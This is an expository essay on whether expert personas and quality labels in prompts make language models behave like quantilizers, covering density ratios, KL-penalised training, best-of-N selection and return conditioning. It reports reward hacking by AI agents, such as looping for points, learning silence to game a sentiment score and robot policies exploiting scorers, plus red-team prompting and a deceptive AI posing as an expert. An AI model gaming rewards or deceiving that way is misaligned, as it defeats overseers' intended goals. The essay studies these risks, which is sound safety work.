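# Prompting language models for expert quality: does it select the upper range of human work?

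## What a prompt selects, and what a quantilizer is

A large language model is a program that takes some opening text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. People who want expert work from a model often add a few words about quality to the prompt. For example, a user who wants a proposal for shortening waiting times in a hospital emergency department can simply state the task. The user can also begin with an expert persona, which is a description of the author, such as "You are a world-class specialist in emergency medicine," or add a request such as "Give the best possible answer." Both additions are quality labels, meaning any text or token that signals how good the following work is.

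One account from AI safety research compares prompting with these labels to using a quantilizer, a procedure that picks at random from the best part of what people would do rather than searching for the single best option. On that account, a user who asks for an expert gets one of the better human answers, with little more risk of something strange than if a capable person had done the work. This claim about a model's output depends on how the model learned to produce text.

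### Text prediction and the base distribution

In pretraining, the first stage of its development, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in books, news articles, code and forum threads. *Out of One, Many* (2022), a paper on simulating human samples with OpenAI's GPT-3, describes the trained model as a conditional probability distribution p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), which gives the probability of every possible next token given all the tokens so far. To write a paragraph, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. The word "home" is much more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but much less likely after "Can you eat".

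People wrote most of the training text, and the text seldom states who they were. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, therefore treat it as the output of a mixture of authors. Let c be the context, u the text that follows, and z an unstated author with particular beliefs, emotions and goals. Summing over the possible authors,

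p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) · p(z | c).

Pretraining pushes a language model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. The prompt makes some authors more likely than others. In the ideal case, with plentiful and representative data, sampling from the model amounts to picking a plausible author and writing what that person would have written.

A thousand answers from such a model to the plain hospital question would include complaints from patients, a manager's bullet points, suggestions from people who have never seen a triage desk, and a few plans by people who have run a department. This spread is the base distribution, meaning the answers a model would give to a task if it imitated the people in its training data and the prompt didn't ask for quality.

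Real pretrained models come fairly close to the ideal, at least in conversation. Kang and colleagues sampled eight continuations for each of several thousand dialogue contexts and compared them with what people had written, using MAUVE, a score on which 1 means that two sets of text are statistically indistinguishable. Pretrained models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of online conversation. The study tested only open models with at most 24 billion parameters, and only on conversational turns, so it is much stronger evidence that models can imitate ordinary talk than that they can imitate a specialist's report.

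The most probable answer is not always a good one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, point out that pretrained models can write high-quality code but often do not, because high-quality code is not always the most likely continuation. A model may also not answer a request at all. When Marks et al. gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model continued it with the metadata of a programming notebook, where such a sentence might well occur. Talking about a base distribution for a task therefore assumes a prompt laid out so that an answer comes next.

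Adding words to a prompt conditions the distribution of answers, which means it restricts or reweights the distribution toward answers that better fit those words. In the mixture formula, an expert persona mainly changes p(z | c), the probabilities of the authors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 100 plausible authors of an answer to the hospital question are emergency physicians, and that the persona raises this to 60 in 100. Physicians' answers are now common, but each physician still writes what they would have written without the persona. If conditioning worked exactly like this, a persona could only change how often existing kinds of answer appear.

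### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for a 2016 workshop. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer chooses a random action from the top n per cent of some distribution, sorted by expected utility. The distribution might be possible actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them.

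Suppose 100 people each answer the hospital question, and someone ranks the answers by how much each would reduce recorded waiting time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws one of the top ten answers, each with probability 1/10. A maximiser always returns the top answer, while an imitator draws from all 100.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the general form. The quantilizer chooses action a with probability D(a)/q if a lies above the cut-off and probability zero if it lies below, where D(a) is the probability of a in the base distribution. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes to choose the highest-scoring action that has any probability under D. The "top tenth" is a tenth of the probability, so an answer that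 forty of the hundred people gave would count forty times, and an answer that almost nobody would give stays rare however high it scores.

That last property is why Taylor proposed the procedure as safer than maximising. The score is nearly always a stand-in for what people want. Recorded waiting time, for example, might fall furthest if a nurse greeted every patient at the door and stopped the clock there, even though nobody was treated sooner. If one person in the hundred proposes this and it ranks first, the maximiser always chooses it and the quantilizer chooses it one time in ten. A worse plan, such as turning ambulances away, might occur to one person in a million. A maximiser that searches every option will choose that plan if it scores highest, while the quantilizer will choose it at most once in a hundred thousand draws. MIRI gives Taylor's general bound, that the expected harm from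 a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from its base distribution.

Programs that maximise a score do behave this way. Carey describes a program that learned the boat-racing game Coastrunners and raised its score by circling endlessly through a single boost without finishing the race. In another case, simulated creatures rewarded for speed evolved long legs and fell over. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. An apple picked at random is very likely sound, but selecting very hard by a flawed criterion may pick out the rotten one.

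The comparison assumes that the heap is mostly sound. *when to use quantilization*, an online post on Taylor's results, gives an intuition for why a heap of human actions might be mostly sound. People who write down a goal may forget some possible failures, but they should remember the ones they often commit themselves, so failures missing from the score should be rare in what people do. *Embedded Agency*, however, treats the origin of "trusted" distributions as an open problem and warns that tightening the selection can seem to improve results until it suddenly fails.

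Carey also tested the method in three simulated tasks, with human play as the base distribution. In one, a hopping robot's explicit reward was for leaning forward, while the real aim was to stay upright and travel. The agent that maximised the reward leaned until it fell. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser on the real aim in all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game. This small body of evidence suggests that drawing from the top of human behaviour protects well against a misleading score but does not reliably beat the average human.

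### A quantilizer in words

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another online post, connects this procedure with prompting. One could build a quantilizer literally by drawing many answers from a model, scoring them and returning the top one, which approximates a draw from the best few per cent. The post also says that a single sample should give top-end human performance if the prompt asks for text by "a good and extremely capable person" who wants to accomplish the task. A commenter adds that an opening such as "here's some Nobel prize winning research" works somewhat like a score attached to the text, because it indicates what sort of research follows.

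Under this hypothesis, asking for expertise works like the ranking and cutoff in a quantilizer. The request would make good human answers more likely and poor ones less likely, without adding anything from outside the base distribution.

However, the prompt contains no ranking and no q. Any ranking has to come from associations in the training text between descriptions of authors and the quality of their work, and impressive descriptions may not go with better work. If people who introduce themselves as world-class specialists tend to write worse advice than people who give no introduction, an accurate predictor will produce the worse advice. The user also doesn't know how much of the base distribution a phrase such as "extremely capable" removes. The post itself concludes that quantilizing a generative model makes it more dangerous to the same extent that it makes it more powerful.

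### Evidence about the author, or an instruction

So far the added words have worked as evidence about who wrote the text that follows. The model continues from "You are a world-class specialist" as it would from a line on a title page. The same words can also work as an instruction for the model to carry out. An instruction to sound like a specialist could produce jargon and a confident tone, which a specialist writing for colleagues might not use.

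Kang and colleagues found that pretrained and instruction-trained models used the same information differently. They had models play a person planning a trip, with a private list of ten preferences, including outdoor seating because of Covid. The other speaker opened with a greeting and asked how the traveller was. The human participant and the pretrained model both said they were fine, while the instruction-trained model asked for Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating. The pretrained model used the list as background about a speaker who had no reason to mention it yet, and the instruction-trained model acted on it at once. Across model families, instruction-trained models expressed on average 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per utterance, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for pretrained models and 0.9 for people. The gap is partly an artefact, because another language model counted the preferences and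 instruction-trained models repeat the wording of their list, which is easier to spot than a paraphrase.

"Give the best possible answer" fits the evidential reading badly. From this phrase in an ordinary document, a reader can infer something about the person asking, perhaps an examiner or an anxious client, but very little about the person answering. The phrase makes better sense as an instruction that sets a goal. It doesn't identify anyone whose work would meet that goal, whereas an expert persona at least points to a group of human authors.

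The difference matters because the assistants people use have gone through post-training, which uses examples, preferences or rewards to turn a pretrained text predictor into an assistant or agent. Developers run the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what they prefer, and much of what they prefer is following instructions. Marks and colleagues argue that the result is still best understood as a character the model simulates. The strictest version of that view treats post-training as one more round of conditioning, in which every training example is evidence about what sort of author the Assistant is. The quantile reading could be compatible with that version, but Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence. They cite work in which small pretrained models, trained further on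 hard chess puzzles, appeared to acquire abilities that the original models lacked. Kang and colleagues found that instruction training moved the models' output well away from human text, as measured by MAUVE. So when a user asks such an assistant for its best work, post-training has already shifted its distribution of answers and given it practice in carrying out requests.

### Three ways to leave the human range

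The human range is the span of work that human authors produce on a task, from worst to best. People can mean quite different things when they say a model leaves this range.

The mildest case is work that is rare but human, such as a plan for the emergency department that perhaps five people could write, and only on a good day. This work is still inside the range, at its far end, and is what a quantilizer with a small q is supposed to produce. It carries the risks that come with very capable people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a brilliant biologist whose beneficial technology also happens to make engineered pandemics more likely.

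A model can also combine the skills of many people in a way that no single author could. One plan might draw on a consultant's clinical judgement, the mathematics of queues and a working knowledge of employment law in nine countries. Pretrained models may tend to do this even when the prompt doesn't ask for quality, since Kang and colleagues report that they struggle to "unknow" what they have learned when the context requires them to write as someone less knowledgeable. The mixture formula, which assumes that one author writes at a time, is to that extent an idealisation.

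Some work is unlike anything in the data, and even its parts have no human source. Marks and colleagues mention networks that reached superhuman play at chess and Go purely through reward, without human games. A quantilizer over human answers can never produce work of this kind, because an answer with zero probability in the base distribution keeps zero probability at every q. A language model might, because its training text contains fictional characters and AI systems as well as people, and it can assign some probability to texts that nobody would write. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes how stronger selection moves from a biologist who is probably alive today to an abler one who is unlikely to exist, and then to a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

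## When a quality label acts like a quantile cut-off

A prompt contains no ranking of answers and no cut-off q, so the comparison with a quantilizer needs some way to measure how strongly a label selects. Bayes' rule supplies one, at least for a model that predicts human text perfectly. Suppose that some answers to the hospital question carry a label L in the training text, such as a line saying that the plan won a prize. Write P(x) for the probability of answer x in the base distribution, P(L | x) for the chance that x carries the label, and P(L) for the share of all answers that carry it. When the prompt includes the label, the model's probability of writing x becomes

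P(x | L) = P(x) · P(L | x) / P(L).

Dividing both sides by P(x) gives the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the answer becomes under the prompt than it was in the base distribution:

P(x | L) / P(x) = P(L | x) / P(L).

An answer that carries the label twice as often as the average answer becomes twice as likely.

### A label on exactly the best answers

Suppose a panel ranks every answer and labels the best fraction q. Then P(L | x) is 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it, and P(L) is q. A model that conditions perfectly on this label makes each answer above the cut-off 1/q times as likely and gives every other answer probability 0, so it is a q-quantilizer. If copies of a common answer fall on both sides of the cut-off, the panel labels only some of them, which gives that answer the same partial probability as in Carey's definition.

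*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the same kind of update for a yes-or-no requirement, such as a rule that a dialogue system must never curse. Answers that break the rule drop to probability zero, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. The simplest way to sample from the result is to draw answers repeatedly and filter out any that break the rule.

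The limit on harm follows in one line. Let c(x) be the harm that answer x would do, which is zero or more. The average harm of a labelled answer is

E[c | L] = Σ P(x) · c(x) · P(L | x) / P(L) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(x) · c(x) = E[c] / q.

The inequality holds because no density ratio exceeds 1/q and no harm is negative. It doesn't depend on the panel knowing anything about the harm. In the worst case, all the harmful answers rank above the cut-off and average harm rises by the full factor of 1/q. If they all rank below it, average harm falls to zero.

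### The effective quantile of a noisy label

Real juries overlook good plans and give prizes to some bad ones. For a noisy label of this kind, let m be the largest value of P(L | x) among all the answers. No density ratio can then exceed m/P(L), and average harm rises by at most the same factor. Since the largest density ratio of a quantilizer is 1/q, the label has the same worst case as a quantilizer with

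q = P(L) / m.

This fraction is the label's effective quantile. It also appears in a theorem of Taylor's that Carey restates. For any strategy for choosing actions, let q be the smallest ratio of an action's base probability to its probability under the strategy. The strategy's guaranteed performance is no better than a q-quantilizer's.

Suppose 10,000 people answer the hospital question, and a label is attached to 20% of the answers in the top tenth and 1% of the rest. That makes 200 labelled answers from the top 1,000 and 90 from the other 9,000, or 290 in all, so P(L) is 0.029. About 69% of the labelled answers come from the top tenth. The effective quantile is 0.029/0.2 = 0.145, and the largest density ratio is 6.9. A harm found in 1 of 10,000 answers overall can therefore rise to at most 6.9 in 10,000 among labelled answers. It reaches that rate only if the harmful answers are in the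 top tenth, and falls to about 0.34 in 10,000 if they are among the other 9,000.

A true 0.145-quantilizer also draws 69% of its answers from the top tenth, but it draws the other 31% from just below, between the 85th and 90th percentiles. With the label, that 31% comes from anywhere in the bottom nine tenths. If the label doesn't favour better answers within either group, the average labelled answer ranks at about the 79th percentile, compared with about the 93rd for the quantilizer. The two have the same worst case, but the label gives lower average quality. As *when to use quantilization* explains, Taylor proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected score for any given cap on the density ratio.

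How severely a label selects depends on how much more often some answers carry it than others, not on how rare it is overall. If the label were ten times rarer in both groups, appearing on 2% of top answers and 0.1% of the rest, P(L) and m would both fall tenfold and the effective quantile would still be 0.145.

The answer that best fits the label need not be a good one, either. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is a boastful press release, and that these press releases carry the label 80% of the time. The average quality of labelled answers hardly changes, but m is now 0.8 and the effective quantile falls to about 0.036. Press releases become about 27 times as likely as before. If the harm is in them, the worst case is four times as bad as in the original example.

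Nobody can look up P(L) or m for a phrase such as "world-class specialist". If a model's token probabilities are available, a user can compute the density ratio of any answer by comparing its probability with and without the phrase. The largest ratio over all possible answers is much harder to find, because the answer with that ratio may never appear in a sample.

### How much quality a weak label buys

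The effective quantile limits harm, but a user also wants to know how good the selected answers are. Suppose the label is a numerical rating, and that both rating and true quality are normally distributed. The top 1% of answers by rating then have an average rating 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Their average true quality, in standard deviations above its own mean, is 2.67 times the correlation between rating and quality, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation.

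| Correlation | Average quality of the top 1% by rating | Percentile of that average | Selected answers worse than the average answer | Perfect cut-off with the same average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 99.6th | none | top 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 91st | about 1 in 15 | top 22.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 70th | about 3 in 10 | top 67.5% |

The worst-case density ratio is 100 in every row. With a correlation of 0.2, a user accepts the possible harm of a very severe selection but gets answers only about as good, on average, as those left after a perfect ranking discards the worst third. A stricter cut-off doesn't help much. At the same correlation, raising the average to 1.33 would require admitting only about one answer in 28 billion.

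Even this slow improvement depends on the bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as the sum of true quality and an independent error. If very large errors are rare enough, as they are under a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, then the average quality of the selected answers grows without limit as the cut-off rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that enormous errors are rare but much more common than enormous quality, the average quality instead falls back towards that of the base distribution. Votes on a website could behave this way. A plan for the emergency department might get a few dozen votes on its merits but a hundred thousand if a celebrity shared it, so nearly every plan with a hundred thousand votes would be one that a celebrity had shared.

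Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are programs trained to predict how people would rate a text. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They conclude that current reward models are consistent with light-tailed error. Their hopeful result also requires error and quality to be independent, which they say is probably not the case in practice. They didn't measure prizes, votes or the word "expert", whose errors might have quite different tails.

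### Three ways to ask for a high score

Some models learn from records that include a score, such as games of Breakout with the points each player earned. In a reply under *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Sam Marks distinguishes three ways to use such a model: asking for a fixed target (satisficer), asking for a percentile (quantilizer), and weighting answers exponentially by their score (optimizer).

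If a user asks for a fixed target, such as 100 points, the model plays like the people who scored 100. A user who is content with that score has a satisficer, decision theorists' term for an agent that aims for "good enough". The selection is more severe when fewer players reached the score. The density ratio is 3.3 if 30% of players reached it and a million if one in a million did. A user who hasn't seen the data can't tell from the target alone how severe the selection is.

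Asking for a percentile fixes the severity in advance. If the user asks for a score in the top 5% of those previously observed, the condition is an exact label with q = 0.05, and no density ratio exceeds 20. Marks says a quantilizer is trivial to build when the data includes scores, but models trained on internet text won't have these scores unless someone deliberately produces such data.

Exponential weighting has no cut-off. The probability of each answer is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score R(x):

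π*(x) = P(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where β sets how gentle the weighting is and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the plan to turn ambulances away, which one person in a million proposes, and suppose that it scores 20 while every other answer scores 0. With β = 5, its probability rises to about 55 in a million. With β = 2 it is about 2%, and with β = 1 it is 99.8%, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer stops at ten in a million. Exponential weighting therefore behaves like a maximiser whenever the score is large enough compared with β.

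This third scheme matters beyond games because it is also the ideal result of a common method of post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to earn a high score from a reward model while penalising it for moving away from the original. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio:

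KL(π‖P) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x)/P(x)).

The training aims to maximise

J(π) = E[R(x)] − β · KL(π‖P),

with x drawn from π. Rearranging the formula for π* gives R(x) = β · log(π*(x)/P(x)) + β · log Z. Putting this into J leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. So maximising reward with a KL penalty gives the same distribution as exponential weighting. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that take a series of steps.

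Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the starting belief and exp(R(x)/β) as the evidence. It is as if the probability of the label, P(L | x), rose exponentially with the score. A strong penalty (large β) corresponds to an uninformative label, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes it as a modest update. Without any penalty, the best solution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or shares it among texts that tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the scoring were perfect.

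A KL penalty still gives much weaker protection than a quantilizer against a rare disaster, because it restrains the average of the log density ratio, while a quantilizer caps the largest ratio. Suppose people propose turning ambulances away once in a million answers, and a model proposes it 1% of the time but otherwise answers as people do. The density ratio of that plan is 10,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08. A 0.1-quantilizer can have a divergence of up to 2.3, but it never raises any answer's probability more than tenfold. Kwa and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. If scores are heavy-tailed in the base distribution, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence by very occasionally producing an answer with an enormous score.

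That didn't happen when they searched for high-scoring strings in one of their reward models. Using the best string they found in 1% of answers would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by only about 0.03. The gap in the protection exists mathematically, but an optimiser would have gained little by exploiting it in that reward model.

### Power and risk

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn concludes that power and danger rise together, because powerful and dangerous results are both improbable under the base distribution. A model that imitates a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world, and also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Asking for a more capable author, or keeping the best of many samples, makes both kinds of outcome more likely.

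Returning the best of N sampled answers makes any given answer at most N times as likely as it was in a single draw, so the worst case is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. Jermyn observes that the method gains little for the compute it uses. Drawing a thousand samples takes a thousand times the compute of drawing one, but provides only about ten bits of selection, equivalent to choosing the better half ten times in a row. He therefore suspects that larger models trained for longer would be more competitive.

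But the bound is only an upper limit, and actual harm can fall as the selection tightens. If dangerous advice about an emergency department comes mostly from people who have never worked in one, a label that favours physicians makes the advice better and safer, as in the example where the rate of harm fell from 1 to 0.34 in 10,000. Jermyn's argument is strongest for harms that require ability, such as the engineered pandemics in his biologist example. The density ratio doesn't measure that danger well, because an able author's mistakes may do more damage than an ordinary author's, even if they are no more frequent.

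One commenter on the post objects that Jermyn makes the wrong comparison. In the commenter's view, quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that don't imitate people at all, in cases where the training distribution is safe and mild filtering is enough, and were not meant to improve on plain imitation. The commenter also expects the statistical trade-off to matter less than dangers already present in the training data, and suggests that training a second model on the filtered answers could avoid much of the computation.

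Marks proposes asking only for the research of a pretty good biologist, then training the model on its own output so that the standard for "pretty good" gradually rises. Jermyn replies that a gradual path might avoid a sudden jump from human-like to alien behaviour, but he isn't much comforted, because it could still end at a dangerous model. The density ratios multiply across rounds, so ten mild rounds that each keep the better half leave only the top 1/1,024 of the original distribution. Jermyn also mentions targeted impact, a technique in Taylor's paper meant to escape the trade-off, but says he couldn't see how it does so.

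Experiments with best-of-N selection show that the power side of the trade-off can fail too. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. As the number of candidate movements grew, picking the top scorer increasingly favoured movements whose scores were too high. With 75 candidates, the paper also tests a softer rule that spreads the choice over several high scorers. The unsteered model completed tasks safely 43.8% of the time. Some settings of the softer rule raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but the softest setting lost most of the gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces the same weakness in language models to reward models that are accurate only on typical answers, and proposes lowering the scores of answers that look unusual.

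### What the bound requires

The bound is a multiple of the harm already in the base distribution. If one human plan in 10,000 is dangerous, a factor of 6.9 may be tolerable, but if one in 50 is dangerous, the same label could make dangerous plans almost 14% of the output. The writers may also have been trying to earn the label. A discussion under *when to use quantilization* considers teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Choosing at random from the teachers above a pass mark works reasonably well if only the weaker ones teach to the test, but if all of them exploit the test as far as they can, the high scorers may be no better than anyone else. Text that people write to win votes or prizes could have the same problem.

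Harm also has to be finite on average. A reply to Jermyn claims that the guarantee disappears unless the hidden cost of each action has an upper limit, and another doubts that useful limits exist. Carey's version of the theorem asks for something different. He splits performance into an explicit score and a hidden remainder, and assumes that the remainder averages no worse than −k in the base distribution and never exceeds some positive c. A q-quantilizer's expected performance is then at least its expected explicit score minus

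k/q + c · (1 − q)/q.

For an effective quantile of 0.145, the deduction is 6.9k + 5.9c. The c term is there because rare hidden benefits may have been offsetting hidden harms in the base distribution, and selection can remove the benefits while keeping the harms. Individual harms can be arbitrarily large as long as their average is finite. But that average can depend on events that nobody has sampled. A disaster with a harm of one billion that occurs once in a million answers adds 1,000 to the average harm, and a thousand harmless answers would give no warning of it. Carey shows that if the hidden benefits are also unbounded, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee.

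So far, P(x) has meant the distribution of human answers, but a real system starts from a model's estimate of it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why a good estimate may not be enough. Suppose that physicians never propose turning ambulances away, but a model trained on their plans gives the idea one chance in a million because the plans alone can't rule it out. The model is almost perfect by the usual measure of training, which averages over what physicians do write. Yet a 0.01-quantilizer built on the model may propose the idea once in 10,000 answers, which is more than any multiple of the physicians' own rate, since that rate is zero.

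Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem can be severe for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to simple ones. In a situation unlike any it has seen, the imitator must assign some probability to the people it imitates switching to almost any simple pattern of behaviour. An agent trained for reward can adopt one of those patterns while increasing its KL divergence from the imitator by only a small, one-time amount, even if the people would never behave that way. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple situations that have never occurred before keep arising.

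They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained agents to write a teacher's side of a conversation, rewarding them when the pupil's replies sounded positive and capping their total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20. Agents with the larger limit learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, which the scoring program counted as neutral. Once the silence had begun, continuing it added little divergence. Agents with the smaller limit also moved toward silence, but less successfully. A divergence of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 looks like this. When another model compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral higher than the agents with the smaller limit 85% of the time.

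The experiment involved only a handful of training runs, and its agents searched for reward, which a model giving a single prompted answer doesn't do. It bears more directly on reward-trained assistants and heavy best-of-N selection than on a user who types "You are a world-class specialist". The difficulty applies to all three, because the density ratio compares a prompted model with the same model unprompted, and so reflects human authors only as far as the model has learned them correctly. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action no more than the lowest probability assigned to it by any of the imitator's plausible explanations, and with the remaining probability asks a person for help. In theory this restores the protection, but they knew of no practical way to build such an imitator.

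## Quality labels the model was trained on

Developers can make a quality label much less ambiguous by scoring the training text themselves and labeling each piece before training. The training data then contains many examples of each quality level, and a user can request the top level in the exact form used in training. This method, called return conditioning, is the most favorable test of the quantile reading. If a label fails to select good work under these conditions, a phrase such as "world-class specialist", whose meaning the model has to learn from scattered title pages and forum posts, will probably do no better.

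### How developers train a label

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) describe one version in full in *Quark*. They wanted to stop GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from producing unwanted text such as insults and endless repetition. Their method gives the model the desired score before it writes, much like the Decision Transformer, an earlier system that learned to produce actions for a stated score. Quark requires a set of prompts and a reward function, which is any program that scores text.

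GPT-2 first writes a continuation of every prompt, and the reward function scores each one. The developers sort the continuations by score and cut the list into equal bins, five in two of the experiments and eight in the third. Each bin gets its own reward token, a symbol that stands for a rank such as "the best fifth". The developers put each continuation's token in front of its prompt and train the model to predict the continuation, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2. A user who puts the best bin's token in front of a new prompt should get text like that in the best bin.

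If the procedure stopped there, the result would be close to a quantilizer. The top token marks exactly one fifth of GPT-2's output, so a model that learned it perfectly would make no pair of prompt and continuation more than five times as likely as GPT-2 does. Selection can be stricter for a single prompt, because the sorted list ranks continuations of all the prompts together. If a prompt nearly always leads to insults, and only 1% of its continuations reach the top bin, the token makes those continuations 100 times as likely.

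Quark then repeats the cycle, in which the model writes new continuations with the top token in place and Quark adds them to the old ones and sorts the larger pool again. The best fifth of this pool comes partly from text that has already been through one selection, so only the KL penalty, and no longer the factor of five, limits how far the model can move from GPT-2. This is a small working version of Sam Marks's proposal to keep training a model on its own better output.

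The main experiment used prompts that tend to draw offensive text from language models. Lu and colleagues trained on 85,000 of them and tested on 10,000 others that weren't themselves offensive, sampling 25 continuations of each. Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude a comment is, supplied the scores. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the test prompts, and the trained model, given its top token, did so for 3.5%. On story-writing prompts, which the training hadn't included, the figure fell from 61% to 1.8%.

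When the new continuations in each cycle came from the original GPT-2 instead of the improving model, 18.3% of the prompts in a validation set still led to a toxic continuation, compared with 3.5% for the full method. A single selection from GPT-2's range therefore seems to explain a large part of the improvement, but not all of it.

Perspective API provided both the training scores and the test results, so text that it wrongly scored as less toxic would still have counted as a success. Human judges who compared pairs of texts rated Quark's less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of cases and more toxic in 7%. Their ratings changed in the same direction as the API's, so the result is unlikely to be only an artefact of the API's scoring.

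### A rank within the model's own output

Bins are defined by rank, so the quality of the top bin depends on the rest of the pool. GPT-2 often repeats itself when it always chooses the most likely next token. In the experiment on this fault, the reward was a diversity score, with 1 meaning no repeated phrases. Plain GPT-2 scored 0.04. Quark with eight bins raised this to 0.35, but about 40% of the two-token sequences in its text were still repeats. Unlikelihood training, which directly penalises repeated words, reached 0.61 alone and 0.67 combined with Quark.

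The rest of the prompt also affects the output. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues trained tokens for positive sentiment. The top token raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 95% after neutral prompts. After negative prompts, it raised the share from zero to 47%, a very large increase that still left more than half of the continuations negative. In the toxicity experiment, the tokens ranked the output correctly, with each better bin's token producing less toxic text than the one below it throughout training.

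### Labels from the start of pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, attached labels much earlier, during pretraining. They trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. A program scored every sentence or line of code and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, depending on whether the score passed a threshold. "Bad" meant offensive language in one experiment, personal information such as addresses and card numbers in another, and Python code that broke the usual style guide in a third. To generate text, they started the model with the good marker.

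Keeping the bad text lets a model learn words, facts and grammar from it without reproducing it when the prompt contains the good marker. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes the method as training a model to imitate internet text conditioned on the scores. In the experiment on offensive language, the average probability of toxicity, as judged by a classifier, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with the marker. Adding the markers only in the second half of training worked less well, with models producing 0.0018 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0013 when the markers were there throughout.

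A threshold like this is far less selective than a request for the best work. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of sentences count as good. The good marker is then a cut-off with q = 0.95 and makes each good sentence only 1.05 times as likely. If sentences are independent, even a text of 20 good sentences becomes about 2.8 times as likely. Such a label can remove most of the bad text while barely changing the rest, so the experiment is good evidence that labels can exclude faults but much weaker evidence that they can select expertise.

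Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts to provoke bad output. Over ten rounds, it built new prompts on the ones that had worked best. The labelled models still produced as little as a tenth of the offensive language and personal information that ordinary ones did, but their scores kept getting worse, with no clear sign of levelling off. Bayes' rule may explain why a marker can't make a model safe against every prompt. The marker reweights the continuations that the rest of the prompt makes likely, and a hostile prompt makes good continuations rare to begin with.

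### When the text doesn't settle the label

Readers can usually tell from a sentence alone whether it is offensive, but many judgements of quality depend on things outside the text. In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested a label of this kind on customer-service conversations. They trained a model on human conversations and had it write replies. They tagged a reply 1 if a similarity program rated it close in meaning to what the human agent had said, and 0 otherwise. They then trained the model further on the tagged replies and prompted it for replies tagged 1.

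| Conversations | Original model | Same replies, no tags | Tag 1 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 27.6% | 28.5% | 32.1% |
| Hotels, trains, restaurants | 13.0% | 16.3% | 17.1% |
| Cinema tickets | 44.6% | 45.0% | 46.0% |

The figures are the shares of replies that would have earned a 1. Every reply in the last column was generated with a request for a 1, so those figures would be 100% if the label always worked. Extra training on the model's replies accounts for part of the small gain overall, and for most of it in the hotel and train conversations. Human judges also rated the replies higher with the tag than those from the original model. On a scale from 1 to 3, the ratings were 2.36 versus 1.98 for similarity to the human agent's replies and 2.85 versus 2.62 for relevance.

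Not even perfect conditioning could have reached 100%, because nobody can tell from the conversation so far exactly what the agent will say next. Write p(x) for the chance that reply x earns the label. A model that conditions perfectly writes x with probability P(x) · p(x) / P(L), so the share of its replies that earn the label is

Σ P(x) · p(x)² / P(L) = E[p²] / E[p].

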